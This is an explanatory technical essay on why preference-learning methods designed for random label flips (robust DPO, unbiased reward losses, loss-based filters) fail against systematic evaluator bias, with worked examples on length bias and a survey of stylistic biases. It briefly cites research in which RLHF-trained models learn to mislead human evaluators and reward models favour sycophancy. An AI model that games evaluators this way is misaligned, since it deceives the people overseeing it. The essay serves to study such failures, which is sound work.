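# Why preference methods robust to random noise cannot correct systematic evaluator bias

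## Preference labels, evaluator error and the kinds of label noise

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing that contains both sound advice and common misconceptions. Developers then train the model to give the answers they want, and much of this training relies on comparisons. An evaluator, usually a person but sometimes another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Choosing between two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so developers can collect many comparisons. The standard procedure for learning from them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

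Evaluators sometimes pick the wrong response. Computer scientists have studied learning from wrong labels since at least the 1980s and have developed many noise-robust methods, meaning losses, corrections and filters that aim to recover the right answer from partly wrong data. Several research groups have applied these methods to preference data. Most of the methods assume that errors are random, with every label equally likely to be reversed. But an evaluator who favours long or confident answers consistently errs in the same direction. Whether a noise-robust method helps with such an evaluator depends on how the labels differ from what they are supposed to record.

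### From a comparison to a training signal

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual pipeline. A language model that has already had some fine-tuning produces two responses, A and B, to a prompt x. An evaluator picks one, and the dataset stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. To turn such records into a number that training can maximise, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward r, a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

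P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.0 gives 0.731 and a lead of 2.0 gives 0.881. The inverse of σ is the logit, or log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so under the Bradley–Terry model the logit of a preference probability is the reward difference. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards.

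In classic RLHF, developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs r for any prompt and response. For each comparison with winner w and loser l, the fitting procedure lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model (in this setting, the policy) towards responses with high reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the model it started from. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy π that does best under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for r expresses the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison, which leaves a loss on the policy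 alone:

−log σ(β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)])

Both losses are minimized by the same reward difference. Suppose evaluators choose A over B with probability q, and let d be the fitted reward difference. The expected loss on this pair is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). Its slope in d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is minimized where σ(d) = q, that is, where d = logit(q). With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore reproduces the log-odds of the choices evaluators actually made, whatever their reasons for making them.

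### What the labels are meant to capture

The observed preference q is the probability that the actual evaluator, errors included, picks a given response. Developers usually want the target preference p, the judgement that the labels stand in for. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi drew much the same distinction for people's choices in general. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for the medicine he believes is best, but it does nothing against his type of the disease. His actual preference is for that medicine, while his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for the medicine that works. Harsanyi calls the actual preference "mistaken" only because it disagrees with the informed one, and he admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

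Preference data has the same difficulty. Anyone can estimate q by counting labels, but p must first be defined and then approximated by some laborious procedure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, are unusually explicit about both steps. They distinguish between an oracle reward (what the developer truly wants), the ratings people give under time pressure, and the automatic proxy used in training. For questions about a long passage, the oracle answer came from three to five people without a time limit, while evaluators had three minutes. For programs, the oracle was a full set of unit tests, 34 per problem on average, and evaluators had ten minutes. Wen and colleagues needed this definition of correctness to measure how often evaluators misjudged programs, which was 31.3 percent of the time before any RLHF. The evaluators judged single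 outputs rather than pairs, but the distinction between oracle and ratings applies to pairs too.

A developer could choose as the target the judgment of the same evaluator with more time, the judgment of an expert, or a verified outcome such as a passed test, and these do not always agree. Suppose one program is easy to read but has a rare bug, and another is ugly but correct. An evaluator with a free afternoon might still prefer the readable one because the bug is easy to fix. A label favoring the readable program would then be correct under that target but an error if the target were passing unit tests. An "error rate" in preference data has no meaning until someone names the target, and much of the writing on noisy preferences never does. For instance, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes annotation as two steps, in which a label first follows true human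 intention and is then corrupted by outside factors such as distraction. This model is workable, but it assumes that a well-defined true intention exists and assigns every human failing to the second step.

The target preference can also cause confusion because it is itself a probability. Even a careful evaluator may go either way on a close pair. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) make the equivalent point for ordinary classification in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They use "noise" to mean the uncertainty that labelling adds to any already in the clean labels.

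Suppose response A is short and better than the longer response B by 1.0 in target reward. The target probability of choosing A is then σ(1.0) = 0.731. But the evaluator favors length and in effect adds 1.5 to the reward of B. The observed logit is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the observed probability of choosing A is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Of 1,000 labels on such pairs, about 378 favor the better response, compared with about 731 from a careful evaluator.

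A reward model that fits these labels well scores B above A by 0.5. DPO trains no separate reward model, but it also learns to prefer B from these labels. With β at 0.1, an exact fit to the target preference would multiply the policy's odds of producing A over B by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the starting model. An exact fit to the observed preference would instead divide those odds by e^5, or about 148.

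### Random, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

Research on label noise describes errors by their flip rates. Write z for the whole item, the prompt together with both responses. Let ρ₁(z) be the chance that a target judgement for A ends up in the dataset as a label for B, and ρ₀(z) the chance of the opposite flip. A recorded label for A can come from an intact judgement for A or from a flipped judgement for B, so

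q(z) = (1 − ρ₁(z)) · p(z) + ρ₀(z) · (1 − p(z))

Menon and colleagues build their analysis on this identity, as do Im and Grigas (2023) in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. The familiar kinds of noise differ only in what the two flip rates can depend on.

**Random flip noise** flips every label with the same probability, so ρ₁(z) = ρ₀(z) = ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adopts this model for preference pairs, with ε below one half. The identity then simplifies to q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If the evaluator in the example had no bias toward length but pressed the wrong button 20 percent of the time, the probability of choosing A would fall from 0.731 to 0.639 and the logit from 1.0 to 0.57. A would still be preferred, only less strongly, and a correction that uses the right ε can recover the original strength.

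**Class-conditional noise** has a constant flip rate for each true label, so ρ₁(z) = ρ₁ and ρ₀(z) = ρ₀. It is useful in image classification, where labellers may mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. In a comparison, the class is only the position of the preferred response, first or second, so this noise most naturally describes an evaluator who favours whichever response comes first. Suppose a label that should favour the first response flips 10 percent of the time, and one that should favour the second flips 30 percent of the time. If the interface shuffles the order, each response appears in each position half the time, and the result is random flip noise at 20 percent. Class-conditional noise therefore adds little to the theory of preference data if the order is shuffled.

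With **instance-dependent noise**, also called feature-dependent noise, ρ₁(z) and ρ₀(z) can vary with the item. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce it deliberately by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. In one example, as the contrast in a picture of a dog drops, the fur and snout fade into a dark silhouette and the likely label changes to "cat".

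This last category includes both items that are merely hard and items that pull the evaluator to one side, and the two matter differently for preference data. If an item is hard, it is natural to assume that both kinds of flip become more likely together, so that ρ₁(z) = ρ₀(z) = ε(z). Menon and colleagues prove that as long as this shared rate stays below one half everywhere, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the clean ones. This follows from the identity, which becomes q − ½ = (1 − 2ε(z)) · (p − ½). Such errors move each preference probability towards ½ by an amount that depends on the item, but they never reverse the preference.

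Several models of preference noise take this symmetric form. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) write the chance of a flip as a function of two trajectories (recorded stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour) and assume that swapping the two leaves it unchanged. If the function is constant, the flips are random. Xu and colleagues estimate ε(z) from features that include the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference in length. Because these two features don't indicate which response is longer, they can be used to model evaluators tiring on long texts but not evaluators preferring them.

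In the length example, a symmetric flip rate ε(z) would have to be 0.765 to lower the probability from 0.731 to 0.378, and that is well above the theorem's limit. If the longer response is instead better by 1.0, the same evaluator has a logit of 2.5 in favour of that response and picks it with probability 0.924 rather than 0.731. No symmetric flip rate can produce this increase, because symmetric flips can weaken or reverse a preference but cannot strengthen it.

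One-sided flips can produce the observed probability of 0.378 if the evaluator turns 48.4 percent of the target judgements for the short response A into labels for B and never errs the other way. Theorists usually require that ρ₁(z) + ρ₀(z) stay below 1. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that the recorded label must remain informative about the true one at each item, not only on average. The biased evaluator's flip rates sum to 0.484, well below the limit, yet the worse response still wins most of the comparisons.

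### Slips, disagreement and systematic bias

Practitioners use the word "noise" for at least three situations, and the remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

A slip is an error that doesn't consistently favor any kind of response. The evaluator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong box, and would have answered differently on another day. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who gave the same response a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. The response only repeated the user's prompt, and they attributed the 47 to careless reading.

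Evaluators can disagree without any of them making an error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both may apply their own reading consistently. If 60 percent of evaluators firmly prefer A and 40 percent firmly prefer B, the observed preference is 0.6 and the fitted reward difference is 0.41, which represents a mild preference for A that none of the evaluators holds. The minority's labels are mistakes if the target is the majority's verdict, but not if it is what the particular user wants. A filter that discards minority labels as noise implicitly assumes that the majority's verdict is the target.

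Systematic bias pushes labels towards responses with some feature, whether or not they are better. Its practical difference from random slips appears when a developer collects several labels on each pair and takes the majority. The table compares a pool of evaluators who slip at random 20 percent of the time with a pool who share the length bias from the example. Each figure is the chance that the majority picks B, the worse response, when the labels are independent.

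| Labels per pair | Random slips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 62% |
| 5 | 25% | 72% |
| 101 | under 1% | over 99% |

The 36 percent in the top row looks high because even a careful evaluator would choose B 27 percent of the time. With random slips, extra labels help identify A as the winner, but they do not restore the strength of the preference, since the share of labels for A settles at 0.639 rather than 0.731. With the length bias, the share for A settles at 0.378, so extra labels only increase confidence in the wrong choice, B.

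This assumes that the evaluators are biased in the same direction. If half the pool added 1.5 to the longer response and the other half added 1.5 to the shorter one, the share for A would average 0.651, and the majority would label the pair correctly. Averaging can cancel opposing biases, but it does not reduce the bias that evaluators share.

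## What corrections for random flips learn from a biased evaluator

Most noise-robust methods work with the labels a developer already has. Some change the training loss to correct for an assumed rate of flips. Others drop or reverse individual labels that are probably wrong. Both approaches are justified when errors are random, but a length bias violates their assumptions, and many of the methods then strengthen the bias.

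### Undoing a known flip rate

Random flips at rate ε turn the target preference p into the observed preference q:

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The same equation can be written as p − ½ = (q − ½) / (1 − 2ε). Random flips multiply the distance between a preference and one half by 1 − 2ε, and the correction divides by the same factor to restore it. With ε = 0.2, the correction turns an observed preference of q = 0.639 back into the target of p = 0.731.

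Ordinary DPO training does not make this correction. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that DPO's preference probabilities therefore differ from the target by 2ε|p − ½|. The error is largest for clear preferences and zero for ties.

A developer cannot apply the formula for p to each pair separately, because most pairs have a single label and nobody knows their q. Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, builds the correction into the loss instead. Write L(A) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label names A as the winner, and L(B) for the loss when it names B. For a recorded label of A, robust DPO uses

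[(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and it exchanges A and B for a recorded label of B. To see why this works, suppose the target judgement was A. The dataset then contains A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the expected loss is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] + ε[(1 − ε)L(B) − εL(A)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The L(B) terms cancel. The L(A) terms have the coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. This leaves L(A), the loss that the clean label would have produced. Statisticians call such a loss unbiased, meaning that its errors average out over the random flips. This sense of "unbiased" is unrelated to evaluator bias. The proof works for any policy, but ε must be the same for every pair and the developer must know its value.

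At ε = 0.2, the correction adds 1.33 labels to the side each recorded label favors and subtracts 0.33 from the other. If 639 of 1,000 labels favor A and 361 favor B, the effective count for A is about 852 − 120 = 732, or roughly 73 percent of the total, which is the target share.

The correction makes learning less precise. For log-linear policies, and when the starting model covers the relevant features well, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error by a quantity proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of comparisons. Flips multiply this bound by 1.67 at ε = 0.2 and by 5 at ε = 0.4. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of n, a developer needs about 2.8 and 25 times as many comparisons to offset those factors. Collecting them is expensive, but more data can at least make up for random flips.

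Conservative DPO, an earlier loss that Mitchell proposed in 2023, has a plus sign where robust DPO has a minus: (1 − ε)L(A) + εL(B). This is label smoothing, a common way to prevent overconfident predictions. With unlimited data it learns ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which applies the shrinkage a second time instead of undoing the flips, and turns 0.639 into 0.583. Chowdhury and colleagues object to it because its expected value differs from the clean loss.

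Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, take another route to the correction. If d is the fitted reward difference in favour of the recorded winner, their unbiased reward-model loss is

−log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Apart from a constant factor, the fraction equals (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d). The loss therefore applies the flip model to the model's prediction, then compares the result with the recorded label. With unlimited data, its minimum is at the same corrected probability as robust DPO's, provided that probability is between 0 and 1. The two losses differ more on labels that strongly contradict the current model, which have almost no effect on training under the unbiased reward-model loss but the largest effect under robust DPO.

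Nobody observes the true flip rate, so Wang and colleagues tune the assumed rate, a. They prove that setting a too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that the target preference always has probability 1, which would mean that careful evaluators never disagree about close pairs. If the target probability is instead 0.731 and the true flip rate is 0.1, an assumed rate of 0.3 raises the fitted probability to 0.962 and the logit from 1.0 to 3.2.

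All these losses use a single flip rate. Liang and colleagues defend this choice by saying that class-conditional and symmetric noise are equivalent in preference data, because swapping the positions of the two responses changes the true label. This is correct if "class" means position and the order is random. But if the two classes are "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better", swapping the order doesn't change the class, and a length-biased evaluator flips the label far more often when the shorter response is better. A correction with separate rates for these classes could capture part of the bias, but the developer would first have to suspect length and then find a way to estimate both rates.

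### The corrections applied to a length bias

In the running example, an evaluator who adds 1.5 to the reward of the longer response chooses the better, shorter response A with probability 0.378 instead of 0.731. A developer who blames the errors on random flips at a rate of 10 percent calculates

(0.378 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.347

with a logit of −0.63. At an assumed rate of 20 percent, the result is 0.296 and the logit is −0.87. The target logit is +1.0, and without any correction the fitted logit would have been −0.5. Both corrections move it further from the target.

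Any assumed flip rate between zero and one half has this effect. The correction multiplies q − ½ by a number greater than 1, which strengthens the preference without changing which response wins. A preference that starts on the wrong side of one half therefore ends up further out on the same side.

The gradient of robust DPO shows how this happens during training. In ordinary DPO, each label pushes the policy towards the recorded winner, with a weight equal to one minus the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives that winner. For robust DPO, the two terms in Chowdhury and colleagues' weight add up to the ordinary weight plus a constant, ε / (1 − 2ε), which is one third at ε = 0.2. If the evaluator only makes random slips, the extra pushes from 639 labels for A outweigh those from 361 labels for B, which restores the strength that the slips removed. If the evaluator is biased,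 the extra pushes from 622 labels for B outweigh those from 378 labels for A, which drives the policy further towards B, the worse response.

The table extends the example to pairs of equally good responses and pairs in which the longer response is better. Each figure is the probability of choosing the longer response.

| Better response | Target | Observed | Corrected at ε = 0.1 | Corrected at ε = 0.2 |
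|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, by 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.622 | 0.653 | 0.704 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.897 | 1.03 |
| Longer, by 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 1.03 | 1.21 |

Three of the corrected values are greater than 1, so they cannot be probabilities, and no finite reward difference fits them. The expected loss keeps falling as the reward of the longer response rises, so training keeps raising that reward until something else stops it, such as the end of the run.

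In principle, an impossible value shows that the assumed flip rate is wrong, because if labels flip at rate ε, every observed preference must lie between ε and 1 − ε. But a developer would notice only after collecting many labels on the same pair, and would naturally respond by assuming a lower rate. At ε = 0.05, every row of the table yields a valid probability, but each is still further from the target than the raw observation.

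Real evaluators presumably have biases and also make slips. Suppose the evaluator forms the biased preference of 0.378 for A and then presses the wrong button 20 percent of the time. The observed preference becomes 0.427, with a logit of −0.30. A developer who knows the slip rate exactly obtains

(0.427 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.378

The correction has removed the slips completely and recovered the biased preference. The method has worked as designed, because the flip model does not distinguish the evaluator's bias from the target preference. If the length bias acts as a bonus on the reward of each response, the biased preferences also follow a Bradley–Terry model. The error bound for robust DPO then still holds, given its other assumptions, but it describes how quickly the policy approaches the best policy for the biased reward. Removing the slips also exposed more of the bias, moving the logit from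 −0.30 to −0.5, which is further from the target.

Conservative DPO pulls every preference towards one half, which happens to move all three rows of the table closer to the target. At ε = 0.2 it would learn probabilities of 0.573, 0.691 and 0.754 for the longer response. In the first row it would still favour the longer response, although the shorter one is better. If the shorter response is better by 3.0, the target probability of choosing it is 0.953, and the biased evaluator chooses it with probability 0.818. Smoothing lowers this to 0.691, further from the target.

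Tuning the flip rate is unlikely to expose the problem. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate in their theory but choose it by cross-validation in practice, trying several values and comparing the results on data held out from training. If the held-out labels come from the same evaluators, a model that has learned their preference for length will score well on them. The advice to err on the high side when setting the rate in the unbiased reward-model loss is even riskier. When the shorter response is better by 1.0, an assumed rate of 0.378 or more reduces the corrected probability of choosing it to zero.

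### When the better response still wins

Solving the flip equation for ε gives the rate that a pair would need in order to turn the target preference into the observed one:

ε = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

The original pair requires a flip rate of 0.765. The formula gives impossible flip rates for other pairs: 1.44 if the shorter response leads by only 0.5, and −0.42 if the longer response leads by 1.0. If the responses are tied, no flip rate can match the biased evaluator, because symmetric flips leave the probability of picking the longer response at 0.5, while the evaluator picks it with probability 0.818.

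One way to avoid negative rates is to assume, as Wang and colleagues do, that the better response has a target probability of 1. The flip rate is then the share of labels that favour the worse response, which is 0.622 when the shorter response is better by 1.0 and 0.076 when the longer one is better by the same amount. This assumption lets us express any observed preference between two unequal responses as a flip rate, but it also counts genuine uncertainty about close pairs as error. The rate for pairs with a better short response is still above one half, so most labels on those pairs favour the worse response.

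When the flip rate is below one half, symmetric flips leave the better response with a majority of the labels, by the theorem of Menon and colleagues. At one half, the labels contain no information about the pair. Above one half, the worse response gets the majority, and more data makes the learned model more reliably wrong.

This majority condition has to hold for every pair, and a low average error rate does not guarantee that. Suppose the shorter response is better by 1.0 in a quarter of the pairs, and the longer response is better by 1.0 in the rest. If every label for the worse response counts as an error, the biased evaluator is wrong 62 percent of the time on the first quarter and 8 percent of the time on the rest. The average error rate is 21 percent, near the bottom of the 20 to 40 percent range that Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite for real preference data.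 A developer who knew only the average could easily conclude that the majority condition holds, although most labels on a quarter of the pairs are wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that their loss extends to instance-dependent noise, where each pair has its own flip rate, if the developer sets one global rate at least as high as the largest of them. Under their assumption that the target probability is 1, this works, but only if every pair's rate is below one half. An evaluator who adds 1.5 to the scores of longer responses violates this condition, because the bias reverses the preference when the shorter response is better by less than 1.5, but not when it is better by more.

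Even where the majority condition holds, only the winner of each pair can be reliably recovered from noisy labels. Menon and colleagues show that if the flip function is unknown, one half is the only probability threshold that carries over from noisy labels to clean ones. Noisy labels can show that the target probability is above 0.5 but not whether it is above 0.7, because an observed preference of 0.6 may be a weak preference with few flips or a strong one with many.

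This can matter a great deal for reward models. Suppose A is better than B by 1.0, but the comparison is hard and labels flip 40 percent of the time. A third response, C, is better than B by only 0.5, but the comparison is easy and labels flip 5 percent of the time. Both comparisons satisfy the majority condition, and both A and C beat B. But the observed logits are 0.19 for A over B and 0.45 for C over B, so a reward model trained on these two comparisons scores C above A, which is the wrong order for a pair that no evaluator compared. The theorem concerns the best classifier among all possible functions of a pair, and Menon and colleagues caution that it need not hold for a restricted family of functions. Bradley–Terry reward models are such a family because they give each response a single score and predict every comparison from those scores.

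### Filters that remove surprising labels

A developer who doesn't want to assume a flip rate can try to find the wrong labels individually. Filters usually do this by fitting a model and flagging the labels to which it assigns a low probability. This is based on experiments in which neural networks learned general patterns before they memorised individual exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be an error.

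*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to comparisons between recorded movements of simulated robots. For each label, RIME calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction. When the label names a single winner, this divergence equals the ordinary loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to that winner. RIME keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold, reverses those above a preset upper threshold and leaves out the ones in between.

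The lower threshold is based on a bound on the loss of wrong labels. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most c. The model then gives each correct winner a probability of at least e^(−c), so it gives the other response at most 1 − e^(−c). A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−c)), which is approximately −log c + c/2 for small c. With c = 0.1, wrong labels have losses of at least 2.35, so any threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates them from correct ones. RIME estimates c from the largest loss among the labels it kept at the previous update. It also adds a margin, which shrinks over time, because even correct labels can have high losses in the new situations the robot keeps encountering.

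Cheng and colleagues know that a poor early reward model can select wrong labels, which then make the next reward model poor too. To reduce this risk, they don't start the reward model from random values, but first train it to reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. They built and tested the filter for an evaluator whose correct preferences flip with a fixed probability.

A preference for longer responses is itself a general pattern that a model can easily learn. Suppose the bias is 5.0 instead of 1.5. Of 1,000 labels on pairs where the shorter response is better by 1.0, about 982 favour the longer response and 18 favour the shorter. A model that fits these labels well has a loss of about 0.02 on each of the 982 wrong labels and about 4.0 on each of the 18 correct ones. The gap between the two groups is wide, as the argument for the threshold requires, but the wrong labels have the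 low losses. A lower threshold of 2.35 removes all 18 correct labels from the training data. If the upper threshold is below 4.0, RIME reverses them, and all 1,000 labels then favour the worse response. Starting from a reward for exploration does not prevent this, because that reward contains no information about the evaluator's bias. Li and colleagues similarly argue that filters designed for uniform noise struggle to detect errors that correlate with features of the trajectories.

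Milder biases also cause problems for filters. ROPO alternates between training the policy and discarding a fixed share of the labels, those with the largest losses. Liang and colleagues found the ordinary DPO loss unsuitable for this filtering because human preferences are often close to even. If labels flip 30 percent of the time and the target preferences are 60 to 40, the policy's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before correct labels are sure to have lower losses than flipped ones. DPO also gives the most weight to the labels that contradict the model most, and ROPO's own loss reduces that weight. With its strength parameter α set to 9, the weight peaks at 1 when the model is nearly undecided and falls to 0.36 for labels that the model firmly contradicts.

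Suppose an evaluator with the original bias of 1.5 labels 2,000 pairs. The shorter response is better by 1.0 in half of them, and the longer response is better by 1.0 in the other half. Suppose also that the model fits the observed preferences exactly, and a filter of this kind drops the 400 labels (20 percent) with the largest losses. The filter first removes the 76 labels that favour a worse short response, which is correct. The next largest losses are on the 378 labels that favour a better short response, and the filter removes 324 of these. The pairs in which the shorter response is better now have 54 labels favouring it and 622 favouring the longer, worse response, whose share has risen from 62 to 92 percent.

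Using several models does not avoid this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, shuffling the data differently each time. For about 25 percent of the pairs, the average of the ten models scored the rejected response above the chosen one. Reversing the labels with the lowest average scores improved accuracy on their validation set. They also tried traditional methods for noisy labels but judged them a poor fit for preference data, because those methods usually assume that errors do not depend on the item.

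As a check, the researchers compared the original labels in the validation set with labels from GPT-4, a large language model. The two agreed on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs whose labels the reward models supported most strongly, 54.4 percent of the pairs with an average score near zero, and only 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the least support. This is good evidence that the vote finds labels another judge would also reject, but much weaker evidence that those labels are wrong, because GPT-4's labels may reflect some of the same tastes as the crowd workers' and, as the researchers note, are imperfect.

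Ten models trained on the same biased labels will learn the same bias. Averaging their scores removes the differences that come from the order of the data, but in the length example each model still scores the longer response about 0.5 higher. A filter that reversed every label with a negative average would reverse all 378 correct labels. A high average doesn't necessarily mean that a label is good, either. When the researchers trained a reward model only on the tenth of the data with the highest average scores, its loss quickly fell to almost zero, and they concluded that it had learned surface patterns.

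A more recent filter, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compares each label with the labels on similar responses. It uses ratings of single responses instead of pairs. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two collections so that the total mismatch between matched items is as small as possible. Here, one collection contains the responses with their recorded ratings, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a recorded rating and a prediction is the distance in meaning between their two responses, measured with a fixed language model, plus the difference between the two scores. It is therefore small only if the responses are similar and the scores agree.

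Pan and colleagues use a partial version of optimal transport that matches only a chosen fraction of the data, ideally about one minus the error rate, and leaves out the items that fit worst. Standard optimal transport would have to match every item, including the errors. The reward model learns from the matched items, and the process repeats. If a clear, accurate answer is mistakenly rated low while similar answers are rated high, the mistaken rating fits poorly and is left unmatched.

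Suppose the raters like padded answers. If the language model that measures similarity places padded answers near one another, high ratings for them are easy to match, while a low rating from a careful rater who noticed the padding is hard to match. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct ratings being more consistent across similar responses than wrong ones, and that this may fail in adversarial cases where the noise imitates systematic patterns. The limitation seems broader than they suggest, because raters who share a taste for long answers would produce such a pattern without any adversary.

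Filters are more useful when only a few evaluators share a bias. If 10 percent of the labels on the original pair come from length-biased evaluators and the rest from careful ones, the average preference for the better response A is 0.70. Labels for B then have the higher loss, so a filter removes them, including those the bias produced. It also removes labels from careful evaluators who preferred B, which makes the remaining preference for A too strong, but the filtered data still favor the better response. Such a filter reinforces whichever pattern dominates the data, so its value depends on whether that pattern comes from the target preference or from the bias.

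Estimates of how noisy a dataset is can have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on several public datasets. It flagged 39 percent of the labels in Anthropic's dataset but only 6.1 percent in UltraFeedback, which was rated by a language model, and 3.6 percent in HelpSteer, which was rated by people. They cited the low figures to support treating the original UltraFeedback and HelpSteer ratings as correct in their experiments. But a low figure shows only that the ratings are predictable, and biased ratings can be predictable too. If a rater always scored the longer answer higher, Cleanlab would probably flag few of those ratings.

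## How evaluators' errors depend on the content they judge

If wrong labels were random, an item's content would not help predict whether its label was wrong. If a model predicts recorded labels better than random errors would allow, that is evidence that the errors depend on content. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a statistical test for image labels. Research on preference data has mostly used other methods, and its findings are harder to interpret because the right answer is rarely known.

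### A test from image classification

Under class-conditional noise, the chance of each recorded label depends only on the true class. Suppose 70 percent of sweater photos carry the label "sweater" and 30 percent carry the label "jacket". The best a network can do is to recognise the sweater and predict "sweater", which matches the recorded label 70 percent of the time. The colour or cut of the sweater can't improve the prediction, because it has no influence on which photos received the wrong label. Averaging over classes gives the lowest error that any network can expect on held-out noisy labels:

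1 − Σₖ wₖ · maxⱼ Mₖⱼ

Here wₖ is the share of items whose true class is k, and Mₖⱼ is the chance that an item of class k receives the label j. A network could still beat this limit by luck on a finite sample, but Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of beating it by t or more on m held-out items is at most e^(−2mt²).

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, a dataset of one million clothing photos in 14 categories. The dataset's creators had published a smaller set of refined labels, which served as the target, and a table of how often each true category received each noisy label. From these figures, Chen and colleagues calculated a minimum error of 38.17 percent. They then trained a network on half of the photos and tested it on the noisy labels of the other half, where its error was 16.05 percent. If the noise were class-conditional, the probability of a gap this large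 would be below 10^(−21250).

That probability treats the table as exact, although the table is an estimate. Someone who knew the true category of every photo could predict at most 62 percent of the recorded labels, while the network predicted 84 percent. The table would have to be badly wrong to explain that gap of 22 percentage points. The network had evidently learned which photos tend to get which wrong labels.

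The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If the order of the responses is shuffled, class-conditional noise reduces to random flips, and the limit is the average error rate. Suppose each pair has one right answer and its own flip rate. Where that rate is below one half, the best prediction of the recorded label is the right answer, and it differs from the recorded label exactly as often as the label is wrong. With two possible labels, a model can beat the limit only by predicting the wrong answer on pairs where most labels are wrong, so beating it shows that the majority condition fails on some pairs.

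The length-biased evaluator would fail this test. In the earlier example, where the shorter response is better in a quarter of the pairs, 21 percent of the labels are wrong, but a model that always picks the longer response predicts the recorded labels with an error of only 15 percent. A developer needs a separate estimate of the 21 percent to notice the discrepancy, since an error of 15 percent would otherwise look like good performance. A dataset can pass the test even though its errors depend on content, because no model can beat the limit if the chance of error is below one half on every pair.

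### Five stylistic features in preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They measured how much each feature sways reward models and whether people share these preferences.

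Ordinary pairs cannot settle this, because a longer response may also be more complete, so the researchers built controlled pairs. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature again. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that any incidental effects of rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 pairs for each feature. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy prompts included an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness prompts were mostly research questions about language processing.

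The target preference was the majority vote of three people. These were crowd workers for four of the features, but for vagueness the authors voted themselves because the questions needed expertise. The authors knew what the study was about, so the vagueness result is less independent than the others.

The table shows the share of pairs in which each group preferred the version with more of the feature. The reward-model figures are averages over four models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

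| Feature | Reward models | People | Agreement among the three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 80.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | 85.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | 74.1% |

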